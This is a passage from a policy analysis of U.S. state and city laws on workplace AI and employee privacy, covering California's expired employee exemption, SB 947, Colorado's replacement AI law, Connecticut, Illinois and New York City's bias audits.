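New York's record supports the narrower claim that unions tend to win what they put first. Unions there put their own members' jobs ahead of rights over data. The membership rate is also a poor guide to which unions care about software. CWA District 1's *Testimony of Communications Workers of America District 1* (2026) gives the union's New York membership as 65,000, or about 3.5 percent of the state's 1.83 million union members.

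### The limit set by federal labor law

Federal law limits what state legislators can do for unions. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 governs organizing and bargaining in most of the private sector and preempts many state rules on those subjects. In *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), the Supreme Court barred states from regulating conduct that the act arguably protects or prohibits. In a 1976 case usually called *Machinists*, it also barred them from regulating conduct that Congress meant to leave to the economic pressure unions and employers can put on each other. States may still set minimum standards for union and nonunion workers alike.

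Part of CWA's list could therefore fail in court. The union wants legislators to ban automated systems that identify or penalize union organizers. The federal act already forbids employers to punish workers for organizing, so a court might strike down a state ban as it applied to private companies. A union's right to test a private employer's software is also at risk, because federal law determines what an employer must give a union for bargaining. The FAIR News Act, a 2025 New York bill, came close to regulating bargaining itself. According to Khan and Bernhardt, it would have required news employers to offer a chance to bargain before they trained AI on their staff's work.

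A rule that a person must review every automated dismissal is much safer legally, since it applies to all workers and does not involve a union. Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy suggests that states may avoid preemption by using their power to protect privacy and civil rights. If so, extending a consumer privacy law to employees is one of the legally safer options, though it offers unions little for their own members.

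Federal labor law does not cover state and local government employees, so legislators can write rules on bargaining for them. This allowed New York to protect its agencies' union contracts from AI. It also allowed California legislators to pass a bill requiring public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their workers, although Newsom vetoed it, as Merchant reports. A state that required the same notice to a union in Ana's warehouse would risk losing in court, so the union would probably have to negotiate for it in a contract.

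## California: an employee exemption that expired

California legislators included workers in the state's privacy act when they passed it in 2018, removed most of those workers' rights before it took effect in 2020, and let that exemption expire on January 1, 2023. The state is the closest thing to an experiment on the employment exemption, because the same employers, unions and legislature operated both with and without it. The comparison cannot isolate the law's effect, since it covers only one state and AI spread through workplaces there during the same years. It does show what each group fought for, and it gives some idea of whether employers' predictions came true.

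### How workers got into the act

In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, spent roughly $3 million to put a privacy measure on the state ballot. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Verizon and Comcast each gave $200,000 to a committee opposing it. Legislators offered Mactaggart a similar law if he withdrew the measure, and they wrote and passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in about a week. The companies disliked the act, but they could lobby to amend it later, which would have been much harder with a measure that voters had approved.

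The act kept the ballot measure's definition of a consumer as any California resident, and its list of personal information included "professional or employment-related information". That category would also cover job histories sold by data brokers, so its inclusion doesn't prove that the drafters meant to give employees rights against their own employers. Employers regarded the coverage of their staff as an accident of hurried drafting, and they may have been right.

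Washington State's privacy bill, whose wording Virginia and many other states later used, appeared in early 2019, after employers had seen the effect of California's definition. Whoever wrote its employment exemption could have been reacting to California, though no public record shows it.

### AB 25 and its end date

Employers asked for a fix before the act took effect, and Assemblymember Ed Chau introduced AB 25 to provide one. Hutnik and Schneider (2019) report in *CCPA Update* that an early version passed the Assembly 77 to 0. The Senate version exempted data that a business collected about its job applicants, employees, owners, directors, officers, medical staff and contractors, as long as the business used the data only in the context of the person's role. It also exempted emergency contacts and benefits records. Delaware and Indiana now have very similar exemptions.

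As the vote shows, the exemption attracted little attention at first. Unions then objected in the Senate that employers were already using software to watch their staff, and that a permanent exemption would settle the issue before legislators had debated it. The final bill was a compromise. It exempted employers but included a sunset clause, under which the exemption would expire on January 1, 2021 unless legislators renewed it. Employers still had to tell workers what data they collected, and workers could still sue over certain data breaches, for $100 to $750 per incident or their actual losses if those were higher.

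The pandemic took up most of the 2020 session, and legislators never held the promised debate on workplace privacy. They passed a one-year extension as a fallback in case voters rejected Proposition 24, a second ballot measure that Mactaggart wrote and largely paid for. About 56 percent of voters approved the measure that November, extending the exemption to January 1, 2023.

Proposition 24's statement of purpose accepted that workers' relationship with a business differs from customers', but also declared that workers' privacy deserved protection. The measure extended the exemption for two years to give employers and unions time to agree on something better. Mactaggart could instead have made it permanent, which would have pleased employers, or ended it at once, which would have pleased unions.

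### The renewal that failed

Employers and unions did not agree. In February 2022 Assemblymember Evan Low introduced two bills for employers. AB 2871 would have made the exemption permanent, and AB 2891 would have extended it to 2026. The unions had their own bill, AB 1651, which would have set detailed rules on monitoring and automated decisions at work. All three failed. A late attempt to put a shorter extension into another bill had also failed by the time the session ended on August 31, 2022.

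Proposition 24 had made the exemption harder to renew, because it lets legislators amend the privacy law by an ordinary majority only if the change furthers the measure's purpose. An opponent could argue that removing millions of workers from the law worked against that purpose. But the main obstacle was that the exemption would expire unless employers got a new law passed, so unions only had to block that law. Virginia's exclusion has no end date, so the same stalemate there would leave workers excluded.

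### What happened after January 2023

From that date, an employee or applicant at a covered business could see, correct and delete her data and stop its sale. Suppose Ana, the hypothetical warehouse worker, worked for the same retailer in California. She could demand her pick log and ask the retailer to correct the entries for the hours when her scanner was broken.

Workers at large California warehouses already had a narrower right. A 2021 state law requires these warehouses to describe their quotas to workers, and a worker who believes a quota made her miss a meal or rest break can ask for 90 days of her own speed data. Lorena Gonzalez, then an Assemblymember and now president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, wrote the law.

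Nobody knows how many workers have used the privacy law. California requires only companies with data on at least ten million residents to publish how many requests they receive, and they don't have to count workers' requests separately from customers'. Lawyers who advise employers report that some workers make access requests before suing, as employers had predicted.

Enforcement on behalf of workers has been light. In July 2023 Attorney General Rob Bonta sent letters to large employers asking how they were complying with the law for staff and applicants, but he announced no penalties at the time. In September 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency, which Proposition 24 created, fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for failing to tell job applicants about their rights. This was the agency's first decision on applicants, but the investigation began with a customer's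 complaint and most of the violations concerned customers.

The best evidence on the predicted harms comes from employers' representatives, who had a reason to report any that occurred. In April 2026 the agency asked for comments on possible new rules about privacy notices and employee data. According to Bloomberg Law's *Top Tech Firms Oppose California Employee Data Privacy Rules* (2026), the technology trade group TechNet asked the agency not to write any, and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) said businesses were "already devoting considerable financial and operational resources" to recent privacy rules. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, complained that access and deletion rights cover an "enormous" range of records, from badge logs to internal investigations. A bankers' group warned that it could be hard to let employees opt out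 of data collection.

These complaints are about cost, volume and rules that did not yet exist. In Bloomberg Law's account, the groups did not describe a company that lost payroll records it needed or had to expose a witness. In 2022 employers had warned that consumer rights would do more harm than good at work. After more than three years, the better-supported complaint is that the rights cost money, which is a much weaker case for an exemption. The law's exceptions, which let a business keep records it needs, probably prevented the worst outcomes.

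On the other side, the founder of MyEmployment, an employment verification service, called outside companies that sell employee data a "major blind spot" and asked the agency to require them to give notice when they collect it. The founder may have a commercial interest in the outcome. The agency has not yet decided whether to go ahead.

### The automated-decision rules

Proposition 24 also required the agency to write rules on automated decision-making. The employee exemption expired before the agency finished, so the rules covered workers without legislators having to vote to include them. The remaining dispute was over how much software the rules would cover.

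The agency's first draft, in November 2023, covered software that made decisions or helped people make them, and it named keystroke loggers, productivity monitors and location trackers as ways of profiling workers. The draft that opened formal rulemaking a year later covered a tool if its output was a key factor in a person's decision, and it still covered systematic observation of workers. Under that draft, the retailer would have had to tell Ana about its pick-rate tracking even if the score never harmed her.

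Business groups said the drafts would be ruinously expensive. Some Democratic legislators told the agency that it was exceeding its authority, and so did Mactaggart, by then a member of its board. In an April 2025 letter, Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to narrow the rules. Unions and digital rights groups asked it to keep them. In May the agency published a much narrower version. Its staff estimated that businesses would spend $143 million on the automated-decision rules in the first year instead of $834 million, and that about 90 percent of the businesses covered by the earlier draft would no longer be covered. The board adopted the rules in July 2025, and employers must comply by January 1, 2027.

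The final rules apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business decides without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Few laws that cover workers require software to have this much influence over a decision before they apply, though a manager who merely signs what the software recommends does not count as involved.

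An employer whose software falls within the rules owes its workers several things:

- It must give notice before using the software, explaining its purpose, how it works and what rights people have.
- It must let them opt out, unless an exception applies. One exception covers any employer that lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Others cover hiring, assigning work and setting pay, if the software works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.
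- If a worker asks, it must explain the logic of the software and how it used the output to decide about her.

The decisions covered include hiring, promotion, pay, the assignment of work, suspension and dismissal. That list is longer than the "employment opportunities" in the Texas law, but the threshold makes it much less useful. If the retailer's software fired pickers automatically, Ana would get notice and could demand an explanation. If a trained supervisor spent five minutes on each case, looked at the score and the attendance record, and sometimes decided against dismissal, the retailer would not have to give her either. It may still have to assess the privacy risks of the tracking, but it does not have to give her the assessment.

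A worker's ordinary rights to see and correct the log do not depend on any influence threshold, so the expiry of the exemption helped most California workers more than the automated-decision rules that followed it.

### SB 7 and the first veto

Unions also wanted a law written for the workplace. State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, which the legislature passed in September 2025, would have regulated automated systems in most employment decisions. *Governor Newsom Vetoes 123 Bills* (2025), from the CSDA, an association of local public agencies, notes that late amendments removed workers' right to appeal and their private right of action from the bill.

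Business groups still opposed SB 7. In *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (Lilly, 2025), the technology trade group NetChoice asked Governor Newsom to veto it and four other bills, and reminded him that money from technology companies had recently helped close a budget deficit.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. In his veto message, included in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and restricted useful practices, such as rewarding staff based on customer ratings. He also argued that the privacy agency's forthcoming rules already covered part of the problem, so the state should see how well they worked before passing more laws.

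Newsom had a fair point about notice. SB 7 exempted calculators, databases and spam filters, but it defined an automated decision system as one that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment, so a small shop's scheduling app could have needed a written notice. His point about the agency's rules is harder to accept, because six months earlier he had urged the agency to narrow them. The rules did not cover a dismissal that a supervisor had properly reviewed, partly because of the changes Newsom had asked for.

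### What changed in SB 947

McNerney introduced a new version, SB 947, on February 2, 2026. It was designed to answer the veto message, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*. The table compares the final text of SB 7 with SB 947 as signed. The first comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), and the second from *SB 947* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy.

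| Subject | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors, with notice for applicants | Employees only |
| Notice before use | 30 days ahead, for systems affecting pay, schedules, tasks, discipline and more | None |
| List of systems in use | Required | Not required |
| Software as the only basis | Banned for discipline, dismissal and closing a contractor's account | Banned for discipline and dismissal |
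| Software as the main basis | A person reviews the output and other relevant information, "if any" | A person must corroborate the decision, or the employer cannot use the output |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | No limit |
| Worker's own data | A copy of the last 12 months, once a year | A "meaningful, objective description" |
| Notice after a decision | Required | Required, and must state that a person corroborated the output |
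| Proof | No special rule | Employer must show that it complied or did not mainly rely on software |
| Enforcement | Labor Commissioner or public prosecutors, $500 penalty | The same, with $500 for each violation |
| Start | 2026 | July 1, 2027 |

Both bills banned employers from using software to break labor or civil rights law or to infer protected traits such as race or disability. They also protected workers from retaliation and let a union waive the whole law in a contract that protects its members from algorithmic management. SB 7 would also have stopped employers from using software to "identify" or "profile" workers who exercise their legal rights. SB 947 covers only employers who predict that a worker will exercise those rights and then act against that worker.

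SB 947 is the stronger law in two places. Under SB 7, a manager with no other information could have reviewed the score alone and fired the worker. Under SB 947, the manager has to find support for the decision. And once someone shows that software was used in a disciplinary case, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules, which matters because the employer holds the records. (The clause on proof mentions a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" where one would expect dismissal. "Deactivation" looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, and an employer may try to argue that the clause doesn't cover dismissals.)

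The manager may corroborate Ana's score with the same data that produced it. If her scanner was broken for three hours, the pick log would show three slow hours, and a hurried manager could treat the log as confirmation. The law bars the employer from using a score that the reviewer finds inaccurate, but it does not require anyone to ask Ana before firing her. She would learn of the software's part in the decision when she learned of the decision. She would also get a description of her data, but she would have to use the privacy law to get a copy.

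The two sets of rules complement each other fairly well. SB 947 applies when software is the main basis for a decision, even if a person makes it, so it covers many cases that the privacy agency's threshold leaves out. It also covers government agencies and small firms, which the privacy law does not. The privacy rules cover applicants, contractors, pay and the assignment of work, but only when no person is properly involved.

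### What the unions gave up

Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show the bill narrowing. An early version let any worker who had suffered a violation sue for damages. Legislators removed that provision, then added an exemption for some aircraft and defense work. Later they replaced "worker" with "employee", replaced the copy of a worker's data with a description, removed deactivation from the bill, and delayed the start to July 2027. According to Senator Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), the original bill would also have banned systems that use workers' personal information to predict their behavior. The signed law has no such general ban.

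Drivers and couriers who work through apps lost the most. SB 7 would have barred companies from closing a driver's account mainly because of passengers' star ratings. SB 947 doesn't cover independent contractors or account deactivation, and it drops the limit on the use of customer ratings. California's test for employment is broad, so a driver could still argue that the app company is legally an employer, but would probably have to win that dispute before claiming SB 947's protections.

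Enforcement is also weak. An employer that fired 40 people without corroboration might owe $20,000, if the state counted each dismissal as one violation. Under SB 947, the Labor Commissioner "may" enforce the law, whereas SB 7 used "shall". Workers may be able to sue under the older Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees seek some Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf, but SB 947 does not mention it.

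Three other union-backed laws that Newsom signed on September 30, 2026 are narrower still:

- **SB 951** applies when AI is wholly or substantially the cause of displacement. Employers must then add that information to the advance notice they already give before large layoffs, relocations or closures, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) adds that the state will study AI's effect on hiring. An employer that blamed falling sales for a layoff would have nothing to add.
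- **AB 1331** bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. California had already banned audio and video recording there, so the new law mainly adds other tools, such as trackers and sensors. According to Fisher Phillips' *12 California Bills Employers Should Watch* (2025), an earlier version would also have let employees leave surveillance devices behind in break rooms and cafeterias and when off duty.
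- **AB 1883** restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system.

AB 1883 deals with an existing practice. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente and whose hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. One of the first disputes under the law may be whether scoring empathy counts as inferring an emotion.

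Newsom vetoed two of the nine AI bills unions had prioritized, both meant to protect health care workers. One, according to Merchant, covered nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. The governor also vetoed the bill requiring 45 days' notice to public employees' unions.

### Money and votes

Supporters described the 2026 campaign as a contest between money and workers, while opponents described it as one between regulation and jobs. Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, said the bills became law despite "millions of dollars spent to defeat them", and Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a group that supported them, blamed the Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry. CalChamber said it opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and potential penalties. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) records that hospitals opposed SB 947 through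 a coalition.

State filings don't show how much anyone spent on SB 947, because California, like Virginia, does not require organizations to divide their lobbying totals among the bills they list. Large trade groups plausibly spent "millions" combined on all their business in Sacramento, but the filings don't show whether they spent that much opposing these bills. The unions' lobbying totals aren't divided by bill either. The 2018 contributions are much clearer, because the committee that received them had a single purpose.

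The unions' most visible leverage was their endorsement. Newsom was in his final year as governor and considering a run for president in 2028, and union leaders said that the nine bills would affect their support. The Labor Federation represents 2.3 million union members, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. SB 947 passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, but SB 7 had also passed both houses. The bill's text and the governor's position changed between the two years. The new text met the objections to notice and customer ratings, so a governor with no plans for higher office might also have signed it. But Newsom had wanted to see how the agency's rules worked before legislating, and he signed SB 947 three months before those rules became binding on employers, so the politics probably helped.

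### How the four explanations did

The table shows whether each explanation fits the outcome at each main turning point. "Yes" means that someone who held that view and knew the circumstances would have expected the outcome.

| What happened | Employment needs different rules | Business lobbying | Copied text | Union strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018: act covers workers | No | No | Partly | No |
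| 2019: exemption with an end date | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| 2022: renewal fails | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2025: agency narrows its rules | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| 2025: Newsom vetoes SB 7 | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| 2026: Newsom signs a narrower SB 947 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |

A good law would set different rules for employment, as SB 947 does. But the need for different rules poorly explains what employers wanted. If they had opposed consumer rights only because those rights fit the workplace poorly, they should have welcomed rules written for the workplace. When McNerney proposed such rules, first in a broad version and then in a narrow one, business groups opposed both.

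Lobbying better explains how strong the protections are than whether workers have any. Business groups got much of what they wanted on the influence threshold, notice, private suits and contractors. They failed to get the exemption renewed, although renewal would have benefited nearly every large employer in the state. Mancur Olson's theory of collective action would predict roughly this result, but unions also fought hardest over the exemption, which is another possible explanation.

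Copying explains California's law least, because the state wrote its own definition. But California supports the wider point that existing text tends to stay in place. In 2022 that text favored workers, and a divided legislature left it unchanged.

Union strength correctly predicts the results in 2022 and 2026, but neither of the two in 2025. Union membership in California changed too little in a year to explain the different results for SB 7 and SB 947. The unions did best when they needed only to block a bill, or when the governor wanted something from them. They are also the main reason AB 25 had an end date, without which California's employers would probably still have the exemption that employers in 23 other states have.

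## Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois and New York City: laws that do cover jobs

Colorado is one of the 23 states whose privacy laws exempt workers, but its legislators have since passed two AI laws that cover them. Connecticut also exempts workers from its privacy law but covers them in an AI law. Illinois put its rules on workplace AI into its civil rights act, and New York City regulates hiring software directly. Once workers were covered, employers and software vendors argued over what the laws should require and how much software they should apply to. For the most part, workers stayed covered, but the duties owed to them shrank.

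### Colorado's first AI law

Colorado legislators passed the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) in May 2024. It defined a consumer as a Colorado resident and included employment in its list of consequential decisions. State Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both this act and the 2021 privacy act that excludes workers, so the difference probably came from the laws' different subjects rather than his view of workers.

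The privacy act grew out of consumer-protection law, but the AI act was about discrimination by software, and federal civil rights law has covered jobs since 1964. A drafter who starts from the list of decisions that civil rights law covers would have to delete jobs to leave workers out. Legislators in Texas and Virginia used similar lists in their AI bills but kept the privacy laws' definition of "consumer", whereas Colorado changed it.

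The act required employers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the software, run a risk management program, and assess each system's impact every year. They also had to tell people about the software, explain unfavorable decisions, and let people correct wrong data and appeal to a person. An employer with fewer than 50 staff could skip the program and the assessments if it did not train the system on its own data.

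The Colorado act never took effect. It was due to start in February 2026, but business groups wanted changes, and so did Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it with misgivings. In a special session in August 2025, legislators could not agree on a rewrite and postponed the start to June 30, 2026. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that criticized the act by name and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026, xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, sued to stop the act, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side.

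Accounts differ on how enforcement stopped. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on April 27. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer while new legislation was pending. Both may be true, since a court can issue an order based on a state's promise not to enforce a law.

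Legislators then moved quickly. A state work group had already drafted a replacement, described in Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. Senators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The lawsuit helped the bill's supporters, because anyone who wanted to keep the old act would have been defending a law that the state was not enforcing. Another cause was that Polis and employers had been asking for a narrower law for two years. The case was still pending in May, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that it could delay the new law too.

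### What the replacement kept

The table compares the two laws. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists the main duties that legislators dropped, and the right-hand column follows the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 act (never in force) | SB 26-189 (from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Employees and applicants | Covered | Covered |
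| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty; older discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk management program | Required | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year | None |
| Influence threshold | "Substantial factor" | "Materially influence" |
| Notice before use | Required | Required, but a public posting is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavorable decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
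| Correcting wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If "commercially reasonable" |
| Small employers | Exempt from the heaviest duties | No exemption |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |

Legislators removed the duties employers had to carry out whether or not anyone complained. Most of the remaining duties help only people who read a notice and act on it, as consumer privacy laws do. An impact assessment might have found that a hiring tool rejected older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones, which an explanation sent to one older applicant cannot show.

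In Colorado, at least, the drafters noticed that the privacy act's definition of "consumer" excludes people at work, and they reversed the exclusion in the new definition. They copied the first half, which covers a resident acting in an individual or household context, and left out the second half, which contains the exclusion. They then added that a consumer "includes an employee" and a job applicant who lives in Colorado.

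Other parts of the bill protect jobs more carefully than customers. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the bill makes new accommodations for insurers, creditors and health care companies. The bill exempts hospitals from most of its rules on decisions about patients, but not from its rules on decisions about employment. A nurse screened out by a hospital's software therefore has rights to an explanation and a review that most of the hospital's patients lack. This reverses the usual employment exemption, in a state where few workers belong to unions.

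The law covers only work that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", so it doesn't protect a delivery driver who is genuinely self-employed. It also excludes routine scheduling and workflow management, unless they materially influence something like pay or selection for a job.

Suppose Ana, the hypothetical warehouse worker, lived in Colorado and the retailer fired her for a low pick-rate score during hours when her scanner was broken. If the score materially influenced the decision, the retailer would have 30 days to explain the software's role. Ana could have the log corrected, but not the score. She could also ask for a review by a trained person who could reverse the dismissal, and who would have to consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output. This review would be better for her than the one under California's SB 947, which lets a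 manager confirm the score using the same faulty log. But California requires a person to check before the firing, while Colorado's review happens after she has lost her job.

It is less clear whether Ana could see the log first. The clause that gives workers the privacy act's right to correct data does not mention the right to see it, so an employer could argue that Ana may correct records she has no right to read. But according to the legislature's summary and the attorney general's draft rules, people may request their personal data.

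The bill also changes who can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley had to persuade a federal court that Workday was an agent of the employers using its software. In Colorado, a developer may be liable under state discrimination law if an employer used its product as intended, and a court must divide the fault between them. Neither can shift liability for its own discrimination to the other by contract.

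However, people cannot sue over a missing notice or a refused review. The attorney general must enforce those duties, and legislators gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, applies to organizations of every size, including nonprofits.

### The argument over "materially influence"

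SB 26-189 applies only if the software's output is a "non-de minimis factor" in a decision and affects the outcome. Legislators let the attorney general clarify what this means, so companies made their arguments to that office. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, the Colorado Department of Law asked the public to choose between two tests.

Under Standard 1, a score counts unless its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even if other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a score counts only if it was a "substantial factor", and it may not count if other information played "a significantly larger role".

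Both standards presume that the software mattered if its output was about the person, matched the result, and was either seen by the decision-maker or filtered what she saw. The employer can then offer evidence to the contrary. Under Standard 1, it could show, for example, that the manager wrote down her decision before she saw the score. Under Standard 2, it could show that she reviewed substantial other information that supported the same decision, understood the subject, and had the authority to decide.

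If Ana's supervisor fired her after looking at her score and then reading her attendance record and two earlier warnings, Standard 1 would almost certainly cover the dismissal, but Standard 2 probably would not. Standard 2 therefore brings Colorado close to California's privacy rules, which do not apply when a competent person is properly involved. It is also a strange reading of the statute, because "de minimis" normally means too small to matter, and a score can matter much less than an attendance record and still cause someone to lose her job.

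In the state's rulemaking, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for Standard 2 in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, arguing that Standard 1 would cover managers who independently reached the same conclusion as the software. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, wanted a strengthened Standard 2. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, had already asked for a tighter threshold in July and cited California's as a model.

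On the other side, three advocacy groups, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, filed joint comments asking for stronger rules. EPIC says its lawyer Kara Williams testified at the October 26 hearing that many of the draft rules would "allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility".

By then the department had largely chosen Standard 2. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) thanked it on the Chamber's behalf for adopting that standard in a revised draft of October 6. This is decent evidence that the Chamber influenced the draft, although the department had written Standard 2 itself and offered it to everyone. The Chamber did not get all it wanted, because the October draft kept the presumption, which Crenshaw says "conflates correlation with causation", and still required employers to name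 the sources of their data.

Crenshaw has a point about causation, since a careful recruiter will often agree with accurate software. But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the employer, unlike the attorney general, knows what its recruiter read and when.

According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the presumption would cover most résumé-ranking tools and most scoring of structured interviews, and it would apply if a recruiter hired from the top of a ranked list.

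The draft rules also cover what an employer must tell a rejected applicant. Under the August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an employer could not explain a rejection just by citing its "internal standards or policies". If a score was a principal reason for the rejection, the employer would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. If the software had guessed an applicant's socioeconomic status from her job history and address, the employer would have to disclose that too. The people suing Workday could have learned from such a notice whether its software had scored them.

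The Chamber opposes giving out final scores because, it argues, people could use them to work out how a model operates. That argument is reasonable for fraud detection but much weaker for hiring, since a rejected applicant who finds out she scored 2 out of 5 learns very little about the model.

The attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups were still asking for more time when comments closed. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months. The department said only that it would concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", so employers who make an honest effort are unlikely to face enforcement in early 2027.

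### Connecticut's notice law

Connecticut's AI legislation also became narrower before it passed. State Senator James Maroney, who wrote the privacy law that leaves workers out, proposed an AI bill in 2024 that resembled Colorado's act. It passed the Senate but died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it. On May 27, 2026, Lamont signed a different bill, SB 5, whose employment provisions mainly require notices. Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026) describes it as narrower than Colorado's new law.

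Connecticut's SB 5 covers employees and job applicants. It applies to software that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or ranking, that is "a substantial factor used to make or materially influence an employment-related decision", as quoted by Mondaq. The CHRO Association's *Connecticut's New AI Law Puts Employers on Notice* lists hiring, firing, promotion and discipline as examples of such decisions, and notes that the law does not cover word processors and spreadsheets.

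SB 5 does not cover scheduling, task assignment or productivity monitoring, which make up most of the software management in Ana's warehouse. Under SB 5, the retailer could use software to set her targets and choose her shifts without telling her. She should at least know that the retailer tracks her pick rate, because an older Connecticut law requires employers to give written notice of the kinds of electronic monitoring they use. Employers do not have to explain in that notice how software scores the results. If the retailer used the score to fire her, SB 5 would probably require a notice, because a dismissal is a covered decision even when the data came from monitoring, though an employer may argue otherwise.

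The state's privacy law still does not apply to her job, so she will learn that software took part in a decision but will not get the rights she has as a customer. The two laws coexist because the later one did not amend the earlier one's definition.

Employers do not have to give the notices until October 1, 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers will have a chance to fix violations first until the end of 2027, according to National Law Review. For the first three months, then, an employer that gives no notice can avoid formal action by starting to give one.

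One duty began earlier, on October 1, 2026. An employer that files the federal notice of a mass layoff or plant closing must now tell the Connecticut labor department whether the layoffs are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change", as quoted in Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*. Ogletree Deakins notes that the federal notice applies to employers with 100 or more employees, so smaller firms don't have to report. The answers will also be hard to use, because a company that replaced its call center with chatbots and one that laid off workers after buying a faster conveyor belt would both answer yes.

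SB 5 also bars employers from defending against a discrimination claim by saying that software made the decision, although a court may consider their tests for bias. This preserves workers' claims and gives employers a reason to test their tools even though they are not required to.

### Illinois puts AI in its civil rights act

Illinois took the most direct route by amending its main discrimination law, the Illinois Human Rights Act. That act already covered workers, so legislators did not have to decide whether to add them. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed the amendment, HB 3773, in August 2024, with an effective date of January 1, 2026.

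The Illinois amendment bans employers from using AI that "has the effect" of discriminating against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for one. A worker does not have to prove intent, whereas the Texas attorney general would have to. The ban applies to recruitment, hiring, promotion, training, discipline and dismissal, and to the "terms, privileges, or conditions of employment". That last phrase should include schedules, pay and probably pick-rate targets, so the law covers software that Connecticut's AI law leaves out.

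Employers must also give notice when they use AI for any of these purposes. Under the statute, this duty doesn't depend on how much the AI influences the decision, so an employer that uses AI to rank applicants must give notice even if a recruiter barely looks at the ranking.

The Illinois law's notice clause refers to notice "to an employee", but the law also covers recruitment, so an employer could argue that applicants are not entitled to notice. The statute leaves the timing and content of the notice to the Illinois Department of Human Rights, which proposed rules in May 2026 and withdrew them in June. Employers have therefore been under the duty for most of a year without official instructions, and even a careless company can say it has complied.

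Unlike workers in Colorado and Connecticut, workers in Illinois who believe that an employer broke the Human Rights Act can file a charge with the department and later sue the employer themselves. They would still need to know that AI was involved, so the unfinished notice rules matter more than they would in a state where only officials enforce the law.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the only one of these laws with several years of results. The City Council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates at least ten business days before using it. The law does not cover firing, pay or scheduling.

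The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. A common rule of thumb in discrimination cases treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city does not require a minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though publishing it would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue.

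The early evidence on compliance comes from *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues. In the study, 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers as a job applicant would, searching for the audit results and notices the law requires. Eighteen employers, fewer than 5 percent, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice.

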